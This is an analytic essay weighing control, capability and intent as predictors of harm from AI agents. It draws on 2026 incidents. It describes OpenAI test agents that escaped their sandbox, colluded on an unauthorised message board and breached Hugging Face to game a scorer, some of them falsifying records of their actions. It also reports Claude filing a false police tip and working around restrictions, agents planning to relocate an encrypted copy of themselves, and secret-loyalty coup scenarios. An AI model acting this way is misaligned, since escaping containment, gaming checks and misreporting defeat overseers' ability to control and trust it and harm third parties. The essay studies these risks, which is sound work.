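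ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker worked at a speed and scale usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups. An operator's own wealth can be a misleading measure of resources. This attacker used the victim's cloud infrastructure, so a prior risk assessment based on the attacker's budget would have underestimated the resources available to the agents.

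When Google published the case in September 2026, it said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. By November it had identified one, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). But *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) reports that the threat level Google announced that month still involves at least one human operator. An attack can therefore be fully automated once a person has decided to launch it.

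### How much the three campaigns prove

The campaigns show that a controlled agent is not necessarily safe. They don't show that controlled agents are as dangerous on average as uncontrolled ones, because there are probably far more controlled agents. Suppose there are a million controlled agents, of which one in 10,000 does serious harm, and 1,000 uncontrolled agents, of which one in 100 does. The controlled agents would cause 100 serious incidents and the uncontrolled ones ten, even though each uncontrolled agent would be 100 times as likely to cause one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

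The campaigns are also slight evidence against the view that capability is the best predictor. The Taiwan system used free software, and the credential thief used a coding chatbot. Many people have access to similar tools and never steal anything with them, so capability and resources alone would not have identified these operators. The tools do help explain why a few people could do so much damage once they decided to try.

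### Maven and the Minab school strike

The three campaigns harmed organisations and exposed people's data, but they are not publicly known to have killed anyone. Maven, AI-enabled software from Palantir that helps US military staff find and select targets, may have contributed to a far worse outcome. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

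Maven is a borderline case because it is a decision aid under military command. Officers chose the targets, and other people and weapons carried out the attacks. The system reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

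The cause of the strike is also in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Armed forces can make such mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government partly blamed outdated maps. If the Minab error came from an old record that officers would have trusted without Maven, the software may have made little difference.

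But Maven could have mattered by speeding up the work so much that officers had less chance to notice the error. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one about every 86 seconds, but officers' time on each target was different because many people worked in parallel and some may have reviewed targets days earlier. Twenty teams sharing the work evenly would each have had nearly half an hour per target. The average therefore can't show that the reviews were careless, but it does show how much staff time a commander would need for careful reviews.

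If Maven did contribute, the case would be strong evidence against treating human command as a sign of safety. It would also support the view that access determines how severe the harm is, since the same mistaken recommendation would have killed nobody if the system's users had no weapons. The case is much weaker evidence about how AI agents behave, and it would be unwise to count the 120 deaths as harm from controlled agents while the role of AI remains unclear.

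### When perfect obedience is the danger

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument against relying on control much further. They argue that one person or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power over a country. People trying to take over a state have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, so they can fail if too many refuse. In August 1991, for instance, an attempted coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

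Sufficiently advanced AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials. If the systems always obeyed a few leaders, those leaders would no longer need the consent of the people the systems replaced. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve an institution. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

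Openly loyal AI systems would be fully under human control, and more reliable obedience would make a coup easier. Secret loyalty would be more confusing, because the institution would believe it controlled the systems while someone else directed them. An assessor who asked only whether a responsible person was in charge might well be reassured.

Some proposed remedies would therefore make AI less obedient to its immediate operator. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful capabilities. A system that refuses an illegal order can still be under human control, since a court or several officials acting together might be able to stop it. But a system trained to refuse some orders might wrongly refuse a lawful one, including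 an order to shut down.

The argument is still hypothetical, and it depends on capability as much as obedience, since a perfectly loyal chatbot would be of little use to someone who needed to replace an army. It shows that more control does not always mean less danger, and that how many people share control, and whether anyone can hold them to account, can matter more than how firm the control is. It does not imply that leaders would be safer with powerful AI that nobody could stop.

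### Whether misuse belongs in a separate category

Someone who thinks control is the better predictor could object that none of this is relevant, because criminals, spies and dictators harm people with all sorts of tools. On this view, the danger of an AI agent is that it might do something its operator didn't want, and stealing with an obedient agent is just theft. Many classifications make a similar distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, treats malicious use separately from malfunctions.

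The distinction matters a great deal for blame. A person who deliberately sends agents to steal passwords is responsible in a way that Andrew, who asked for a better place on a waitlist, is not. The developer may share the blame if it was careless about safeguards, but a court would still consider what the operator intended.

Whether a human controls the agent also affects which remedies work. Police can arrest a thief, and a company can ban a customer's account, as Anthropic did. Neither measure would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI's own agents coordinated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A better off switch also won't stop misuse if only the criminal can use it.

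A forecast of total damage, though, will be wrong if it leaves out misuse. An official in Taiwan whose records were stolen is no less harmed because the agents followed instructions. A hospital deciding how much to spend on defending its network needs to know how likely an intrusion is and how bad it could be, whoever or whatever starts it. Incident monitoring sometimes includes misuse. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, covers attackers' use of AI agents, although its text is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view.

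Excluding misuse would also bias the comparison by making control look like a better sign of safety than it is, because it would remove most of the cases in which a controlled agent does serious harm. Similarly, counting only accidental shootings would help someone design a safety catch for a gun, but it would badly underestimate the number of people who get shot.

A more sophisticated version of the objection is that these agents were out of control because their developers had lost control of them. The attackers did get around developers' rules in at least two of the campaigns. In the espionage case they told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and the Taiwan hackers presented their campaign as authorised testing. But Anthropic could still cut off the accounts and did so once it knew what was happening, so it had mainly lacked knowledge of the misuse rather than the ability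 to stop it. When anyone can download and run a model, its developer doesn't control the harmless copies either. Counting every copy as uncontrolled would make the category too broad to help a regulator find the harmful ones.

The objection is stronger if it is about how much harm the agents added. If an intelligence service would have stolen the same records with human hackers, the agent's capability would explain little of the harm. This seems more plausible for the espionage group, which Anthropic calls well-resourced, than for the credential thief, who apparently did in hours what would usually have taken a larger organisation. Forecasting the damage that a new agent will add requires estimating what its likely operators could do without it, and none of the three investigations does this.

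## Agents outside human control and how much harm they have done

A lack of human direction does not seem to be enough to make an agent dangerous. Researchers have closely studied two groups of agents that people deliberately left to run their own affairs, and neither seems to have done much harm. In July 2026, by contrast, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers without anyone telling them to. They did real damage, although much less than their access would have allowed.

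### Six agents with $600 each

A story about AI agents that spread online in 2026 is based on a real experiment, but the researchers' own account is quite different. In the online version, a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five died out, and the sixth, called Sami, survived by finding freelance work. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats this version but warns that it comes from a single thread on X.

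*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiment as artificial life, a field that tries to build systems that keep themselves going as organisms do. The experiment ran six agents on OpenClaw, five using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and one using a smaller model on local hardware. Each agent started with $600 and spent some of it on every call to its model. An agent that ran out of money was supposed to stop for good. The agents had no assigned task. A post in the name of sami, one of the agents, gives its instructions as "Live freely" and describes the $600 as thirty days' budget (*$600 to Live*, sami openlife).

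None of the six earned enough to cover its costs before its money ran out, so on May 9 the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. They were still running the experiment with six agents in mid-June, about twelve weeks after it began. Some of the agents may have stopped since then, but up to that point sami had not outlasted the others by supporting itself, because the researchers were paying for it too.

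Sami compiled some of its essays into a short book, which a stranger bought for $5. The researchers count this as the first money any of the agents earned on its own. Another post in its name, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), also reports $50 for building a bot for an early client. The $2,370 is 79 days multiplied by a budget of $30 a day, but the researchers' figures imply that sami spent at most about $1,100 over that time. By either figure, sami earned only a small fraction of what it cost to run.

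There is no sign that the agents seriously harmed anyone. They posted a lot of material that few people wanted, and at least one reader dismissed it as "slop". sami wrote that one publishing platform banned its account and another suspended it. In the most worrying episode, an agent called liv accepted an API key (a password for a software service) from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

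Masumori and colleagues say they saw no harmful escalation, no seizure of resources and no attempt to get around containment. This is slightly more reassuring because in late April they had removed a default instruction telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. However, the agents designed a way to move an encrypted copy of an agent after its host machine failed. The researchers present this as mutual aid, but a more capable group of agents with a working version could be harder to shut down.

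The researchers opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures, made changes the agents requested, monitored their behaviour and could halt any of them, so the story's claim that they "walked away" is wrong. The agents lacked day-to-day human direction, but their good record is still partly a record of agents under supervision, and Masumori and colleagues say it is no guarantee of safety.

Lack of money was only one of the agents' limitations. The researchers found that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is much worse at finding and solving the problems it must solve to keep running. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, blocked the agents from many services. The agents had few ways to turn the skill they had into income or influence.

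### Agents with their own wallets

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and a team at the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, went further in protecting agents from human interference. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed it for four months. Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that stops even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. Each agent also held the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet and used the funds to pay for its computing.

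To raise money, each agent issued a meme coin, a token whose price depends mostly on its popularity, and promoted it on X. If the token's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent's program was supposed to shut it down. The original agent had 13 descendants, in four generations of two, six, four and one. When Hu and Rong wrote, only the original was still running. Its token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

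That is a lot of money for an agent with no remarkable skills. Hu and Rong think public attention could affect a new agent's prospects more than the rules in its code. They also mention Terminal of Truths, an earlier agent that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen after attracting an audience with absurd posts. An agent can therefore have large resources without much capability, because a speculative market may give a fairly weak agent a large budget. In these cases the budget did not give the agents any obvious power to do harm.

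Spore.fun also attracted a lot of exploitation, much of it aimed at the agents. Traders known as snipers, some of them bots, watched the agents' public wallets and bought new tokens as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers changed the launch procedure to make this harder, but some legitimate users complained that the first fix penalised them. Other people found that they could repeat an insult until an agent stored it in memory and began using it.

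Two of the original agent's offspring, Adam and Eve, began with identical code but diverged as they accumulated different memories. Tong planned for Adam's line to launch tokens without protection against snipers, hoping that a few would succeed spectacularly even if many failed. Eve's line would limit individual contributions and set aside money for trading and running costs. Adam's approach presumably exposed buyers to more risk, although both agents had the same underlying capability.

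People who bought a token before its price collapsed are the most likely to have lost money. Hu and Rong infer these losses but do not measure them. A token's market value is a poor guide to the size of the losses, because it is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, and most holders could not have sold at that price. Snipers also share some of the blame, and many buyers of meme coins know they are gambling. Spore.fun probably did more harm than OpenLife, but the harm seems to have fallen mostly on people who chose to trade.

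People also kept some control over these agents. Their developers could end any of them with a kill switch. X limited how often they could post, could suspend their accounts, and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. The protected hardware kept the machine's owner out, but it could not protect the agents from their developers or the companies they depended on. Such an agent would be much harder to stop if it had no kill switch and could move between several hosts and platforms.

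### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more skilled and had far more compute. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards it uses for customers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them, which were all supposed to work in isolation, began communicating on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. Some agents escaped their test environment, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

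Fortune (2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13. The most serious part began on July 11, when agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, it took them under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

The agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for other Hugging Face systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The private data they took included a large file from a user's account and some rows from private datasets. They copied part of what they found into public datasets. Much of the data was for testing AI models and was probably less sensitive than medical or financial records. Before reaching Hugging Face, the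 agents used accounts and software belonging to customers of two other services.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face or affect customer data or products.

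In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that it found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and that its own published software was clean. This matters because malicious code planted in a popular model could have harmed many of the people who downloaded it. The agents did alter one private code repository and propose adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached any released software.

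*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases and no sign of agents writing to them from the machines it examined. It cautions that a search of the available logs cannot prove that nothing else left the system. Hugging Face published its statement only three days after cutting the agents off, when it was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data.

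Most of the known harm was probably the work of cleaning up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and advised its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI rebuilt one of its own clusters and paused some training while it improved its security. The harm fell mainly on these two technology companies, and there are no reports of physical injury or lasting disruption to a service the public depends on.

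"Uncontrolled" describes these agents more accurately than the ones in OpenLife or Spore.fun, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack or knew about it while it was happening. But OpenAI owned the computers and could have stopped the tests at any time. Its staff had also seen some of the warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

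### A health data portal and a false police tip

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. This appears to be the intrusion that Prime Minister Albanese described to reporters in September, when the government first learned of it. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

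In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

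In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Filling in a web form takes very little skill, so a weak model could also act outside its instructions as the one in the Philadelphia case did. The harm from a false tip depends mostly on the people who receive it. If detectives had believed this one, they might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. The spam label prevented that, and the label had nothing to do with the model's capability or Anthropic's control over it.

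Both incidents also show that low estimates of harm from uncontrolled agents could rise as more is discovered. The Australian government heard of one incident after about three months, and the Philadelphia police heard of the other after about two. Other agents may have done things that nobody has noticed yet, and quiet harms, such as copying data, are the easiest to miss.

### How far capability explains the difference

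These cases fit the view that capability and resources determine how much harm an agent does. The OpenLife agents had small budgets and little access, and did almost no harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had strong hacking skills and enormous amounts of compute, and did the most harm. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models just to investigate what the OpenAI agents had done, more than 100 times the combined starting budgets of the six OpenLife agents.

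However, the two groups differed in many other ways. OpenLife had only six agents, and rare behaviour is much easier to see among tens of thousands. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, so that the 1,200 on the message board were 6 percent of them. If each of six other agents independently had the same 6 percent chance of doing something similar, there would be a 69 percent chance that none did. The fact that six agents did no harm is therefore weak evidence about what a much larger number would do.

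The agents also had different tasks. OpenAI asked its agents to break into software, and some of their tasks were impossible to complete as intended. The OpenLife agents spent their time writing essays, composing music and trying to sell things. A weaker agent told to hack might do more harm than a highly capable one that spent its time as the OpenLife agents did.

The low cost of the AI Security Institute's simulated intrusions suggests that low budgets are also becoming less reassuring. A hostile agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra with $600 would be much more worrying than sami was with the same amount. OpenLife is evidence that poor agents do little harm when they have moderate skills and no hostile purpose, but it is weaker evidence that poor agents are safe in general.

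The damage at Hugging Face may instead have been limited because the agents had narrow goals and the victims were lucky. Agents with access to production servers and private code could have deleted data or threatened to publish it, but these agents were looking for information about a test, so they had little reason to do either. Fortune reports that they used a setting that simulates a command without carrying it out, and that most of their 17,600 actions failed.

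Timing also helped limit the harm. A large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of July 12, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. If the coordinators had kept going, or if the company had taken another week to notice, the agents might have taken much more. But they might also have found nothing else useful, since the attack was already producing little that would help them fool the scorer.

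The choice of victim was also partly chance. The agents had a reason to go to Hugging Face because it hosts material related to the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar breach could hit a bank or a hospital. Agents with the same skills and narrow goal could then do much more harm, because people might lose access to their money or miss urgent treatment.

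Restraint among the agents explains less, because a few refusals could do little to limit such a large operation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that declined to take part, and an exchange in which one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and another told it not to. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon joined it.

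Capability and access made much greater damage possible, but luck and narrow goals limited it. An OpenLife agent with the worst possible intentions could have sent spam or run a small scam, but it probably could not have taken over part of a major AI platform. The cases therefore support the capability thesis as a claim about how severe harm could be, but they are much less helpful for forecasting how much harm a capable agent will actually do.

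These incidents also don't include the agents that worry people most, capable ones that nobody can stop, which might do much more harm. Someone could have shut down each agent described here, and the people or companies responsible mostly did so once they had a reason to. This may be why the harm stayed limited even in the worst incident.

Some direct evidence suggests that supervision and instructions matter when capability stays roughly the same. After the agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. Adding the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

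OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and a hundredth as many attempts does not necessarily mean a hundredth of the harm. The instructions may also have changed what the model was trying to do without making it easier to stop. Even so, such a large difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that control status does not help predict harm once capability and resources are known.

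## What the agent or its operator is trying to do

Neither control status nor capability covers what an agent, or the person directing it, is trying to do. An agent that repairs security flaws and one that exploits them could have the same skills, the same budget and equally attentive operators.

### The two campaigns of July 2026

The attacks on Taiwan's government and on Hugging Face happened within about two weeks of each other. In both, AI agents broke into computer systems, collected passwords and copied private data, but for very different reasons.

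| | Taiwan | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | People chose the target and launched the agents | Nobody directed the attack |
| Agents | Up to eight at once | About 700 |
| Models | Publicly available | Mostly an unreleased OpenAI research model |
| Aim | To enter government systems and take records | To pass a test of hacking skill |
| Main known harm | 85 cracked accounts and over 2,500 stolen personnel records | 41 compromised servers, some copied private data and a large clean-up |

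The purpose of the Taiwan attack was to steal records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that each agent in a wave had its own target or technique. The hackers presumably wanted to use the records, so the more the campaign succeeded, the more harm it did.

The harm at Hugging Face was a side effect. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The analysis labelled 97 as seeking information about the test's scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, so the numbers are approximate.

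The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The version OpenAI used did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents' aim also affected what they chose not to do. One agent had a key that could delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but it decided on ethical grounds not to use it. A saboteur would have had reason to use the same key.

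A forecaster using either control or capability would have ranked the Hugging Face agents as the more dangerous group, since they were less controlled, more capable and far more numerous. That ranking may not be right, because although the Hugging Face agents compromised more machines than the Taiwan attackers are known to have compromised, the personnel records the Taiwan attackers stole could do harm for years. A defender could not have used either criterion to decide whether to protect personnel files or test data.

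Two cases can't show how much aims matter. The campaigns also differed in the number of agents, their skill, who directed them and how well the victims defended themselves. Any of these could explain a difference in harm, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. Measuring the effect of aims would take many runs of one model with the same tools, budget and supervision, varying only the goal.

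### Threat as capability multiplied by intent

People who study war have long combined what an adversary can do with what it wants to do. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer put the idea as a formula:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the formula to Singer's paper on disarmament, which proposed transferring weapons to United Nations custody. That would have reduced the threat by reducing capability. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended differently, because the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent. Most Soviet nuclear weapons still existed.

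The formula multiplies capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either is zero. British nuclear weapons could kill millions of people in France, but the French government does not treat them as a threat. Similarly, an agent's budget, skill and reach only limit how much damage it could do, and intent determines how much of that damage the agent or its operator would try to do.

Singer's formula, applied literally to AI agents, fails when the harm is unintended. The agents at Hugging Face showed little sign of wanting to hurt the company, so multiplying their capability by their hostile intent would give a threat close to zero. For AI agents, it is better to ask how much damage an agent would do in pursuing its aims, whether or not the damage is the purpose. For example, an agent that aims only to pass a test may do damage if it decides that it can't pass honestly.

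The well-known difficulty with the formula is that intent is hard to observe. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how two American administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged those of Nazi Germany. The evidence best fits the view that leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely heavily on the adversary's weapons, which they know most about. If an agency infers intent from weapons and then multiplies it by capability, it counts the weapons twice.

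Even public statements of intent can fail to persuade people. According to the security website War on the Rocks, Vladimir Putin's essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians alarmed analysts in the summer before the 2022 invasion, but they concluded that an invasion was imminent only after obtaining intelligence about specific plans.

Intent can also change faster than capability. A country needs years to build an army, but a new government can decide to use it within days. An AI agent's aims can change within minutes. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

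### Propensities, motivations and options

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) applies much the same idea to AI models. It proposes separate tests for whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, manipulation or acquiring weapons, and whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully. The paper defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It notes that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to do this much harm often fail, so intent without capability is not enough.

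Their tests of propensity cover both a model's own behaviour, such as whether it resists shutdown, and whether it refuses to help malicious users. A model with no harmful goals of its own might still do whatever a criminal asks. *ANCHOR* (2026) focuses on this risk, testing whether agents that can run commands on a computer will help malicious users with, for example, large-scale fraud or developing a biological weapon. It argues that earlier evaluations looked at capabilities in isolation.

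Shevlane and colleagues expect propensity to be harder to test than capability. If a model says in a test that it doesn't object to being shut down, that is weak evidence of what it would do given a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only until the test is over.

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of preventing an AI agent from seeking power that nobody meant it to have. Motivation control shapes what the agent wants, and option control shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. He gives the example of an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50 percent chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false identity.

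Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances (A), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (I), how much she fears failing (F) and how satisfied she is with her present job (S). If p is her chance of success, she steals if, roughly,

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Suppose A is 10, I is 2, F is 4 and S is 1. With a 50 percent chance of success, the left side is 2, so she steals. Better security that cuts her chance to 45 percent would lower it to 1.4, and slightly stronger scruples, with I at 3, would lower it to 1.5. Either change alone leaves the left side above S, but together they lower it to 0.95, so she stays honest. Societies likewise prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI focus too much on extreme cases, in which the agent either has perfect motives or has no dangerous options,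 so that its motives don't matter.

The framework fits the Hugging Face attack quite well. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent working honestly on such a task had almost no chance of passing, so S, in Carlsmith's terms, was very low. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping. This should raise S, but it doesn't change what the agents can do or who can switch them off.

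An agent's aims also matter more to other people's safety when it is better at getting around obstacles. If it is almost certain to succeed (p is close to 1), fear of failure has little effect on its choice. If it also has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that it has few scruples about. Its choice then depends mainly on whether it values the power more than its best alternative.

### How control connects the operator's aims to the outcome

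An agent and its operator can have different aims, as OpenAI and its agents did in the hacking test, and control determines whose aims the outcome follows. Let g, between 0 and 1, be how closely the operator's control makes the agent's actions follow the operator's aims. Let Ho be the harm that would result from carrying out the operator's aims, and Ha the harm from carrying out the agent's own. As a rough approximation,

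expected harm = g × Ho + (1 − g) × Ha.

Increasing g replaces some of the agent's aims with the operator's, so it lowers harm if Ho is smaller than Ha and raises it if Ho is larger. Suppose a hospital operates the agent, Ho is 1 and Ha is 10. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected harm from 5.5 to 1.9. If an extortionist operates the same agent and Ho is 100, the same increase in g raises the expected harm from 55 to 91.

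Someone who did not know the operators' aims could easily misread the evidence. If there were ten such hospitals for every extortionist, control would reduce the hospitals' combined harm by 36 and increase the extortionist's by 36. Total harm would stay the same, so control would appear to have no effect on it, although it would make a large difference for every operator in the sample.

The formula leaves out mistakes that neither the operator nor the agent wants. Supervision can catch these too, which helps the hospital's patients but hurts the extortionist's victims. The formula also treats the agent's aims as fixed, but developers shape them in training. If a developer has trained a model to refuse criminal requests, Ha may be well below Ho when a criminal uses it, and the victims are then better off if the criminal has poor control over it. The spies who told Claude that they worked for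 security firms were, in effect, trying to increase g by deceiving it about their aims.

### Whether to ignore aims because nobody can verify them

Someone who favours capability could accept all this and still leave aims out of a forecast, because people lie about their aims and nobody can reliably read an AI agent's motives. Similarly, *Deterrence and Perception* says that in conflicts between states, it is generally easier to judge what counts as harm than to estimate whether a state will carry out its threats.

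Shevlane and colleagues propose a cautious rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims are bad. This is sensible when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot know who will use them later and cannot take them back.

The rule is much less useful as a forecast. Because it assumes the worst of everyone, it predicts the same harm from a hospital's copy of a model as from an extortionist's. Shevlane and colleagues instead use capability to decide how much evidence about aims to ask for. They would allow a developer to deploy a dangerous model if there were very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model would behave as intended.

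Evidence about aims can also be useful without being conclusive. Suppose one in 10,000 users of a strong hacking model intends to attack someone, but one in 100 does among users who ask it to probe a government network without showing that they have permission. Ninety-nine of every 100 people in the second group would be innocent, but a forecaster who ignored the request because it was inconclusive would underestimate the share of attackers in that group by a factor of 100.

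Some evidence of intent is worthless. Yarhi-Milo reviews theories of international relations according to which states should ignore "cheap talk", because a hostile government can make reassuring statements as easily as a peaceful one. The Taiwan hackers' claim to be doing authorised testing was cheap talk. Written permission that a developer could check with the network's owner would be much harder to fake.

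Some aims are also predictable. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025. The origin of the July campaign remains unconfirmed, but anyone could have predicted in January that somebody would try to break into Taiwanese government systems that year. It would have been harder to predict which free software the attackers would use.

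Investigators can often read the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, which gives them evidence of its aims that intelligence agencies rarely have about people. This evidence is imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of the agents' actions. In these cases, the agents ran small experiments to fool the scorer and did not seem interested in altering their recorded reasoning. An agent that wanted to mislead human investigators might alter its reasoning too.

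*Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an article in a CIA journal, says an intelligence officer should estimate what an enemy can do and, where the information allows, how likely the enemy is to do each of those things. For a newly released model with millions of unknown future users, there may be very little information for judging likelihood, so a forecaster may have to rely mostly on capability. More information is usually available about an agent that already has an owner, a task and a log of its actions.

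## How loss of control changes an agent's future resources and how long harm lasts

An assessment of an agent's skill and budget describes them only at the time it is made. If the operator is paying attention, the budget stays close to what the operator set, and any harm ends when the operator shuts the agent down. If nobody can stop the agent, it may run out of money within a week, or it may earn more, buy more compute and keep running for years. Its current resources don't show which will happen. This is the best argument for using control status as a predictor, because control affects both an agent's future resources and how long it can use them.

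Suppose an agent can do $50 of harm a day. Its resources double every 30 days, and the harm it can do grows in proportion. After 360 days, or 12 doublings, it can do about $205,000 of harm a day. On the first day, an assessor would have ranked it far below a supervised agent that could do $10,000 of harm a day, but it would overtake that agent in the eighth month.

Let r be the daily harm at the start, g the daily growth rate and T the time to stop in days. If growth is steady, then

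total harm = r(e^(gT) − 1) / g,

where e is about 2.718. Doubling every 30 days corresponds to a g of about 0.023, or 2.3 percent a day. If g is zero, the total is simply r × T. The table shows the total for an agent that starts at $50 a day.

| Resources | Stopped after 14 days | Stopped after 180 days | Stopped after 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every 30 days | $600 | $2,100 | $2,200 |
| Stay the same | $700 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
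| Double every 60 days | $760 | $30,000 | $270,000 |
| Double every 30 days | $830 | $136,000 | $8.9 million |

The growth rate hardly matters if someone stops the agent within two weeks, but it matters more than any other factor if the agent runs for a year. If an agent's resources halve every month, its total never passes about $2,200, even if nobody stops it.

No agent could keep growing at a constant rate, because it would run out of customers, victims or spare computers. The formula also assumes that the agent does as much harm as its resources allow. An agent that earned its money honestly and spent it on keeping itself running might do no harm.

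### Earning, copying and adapting

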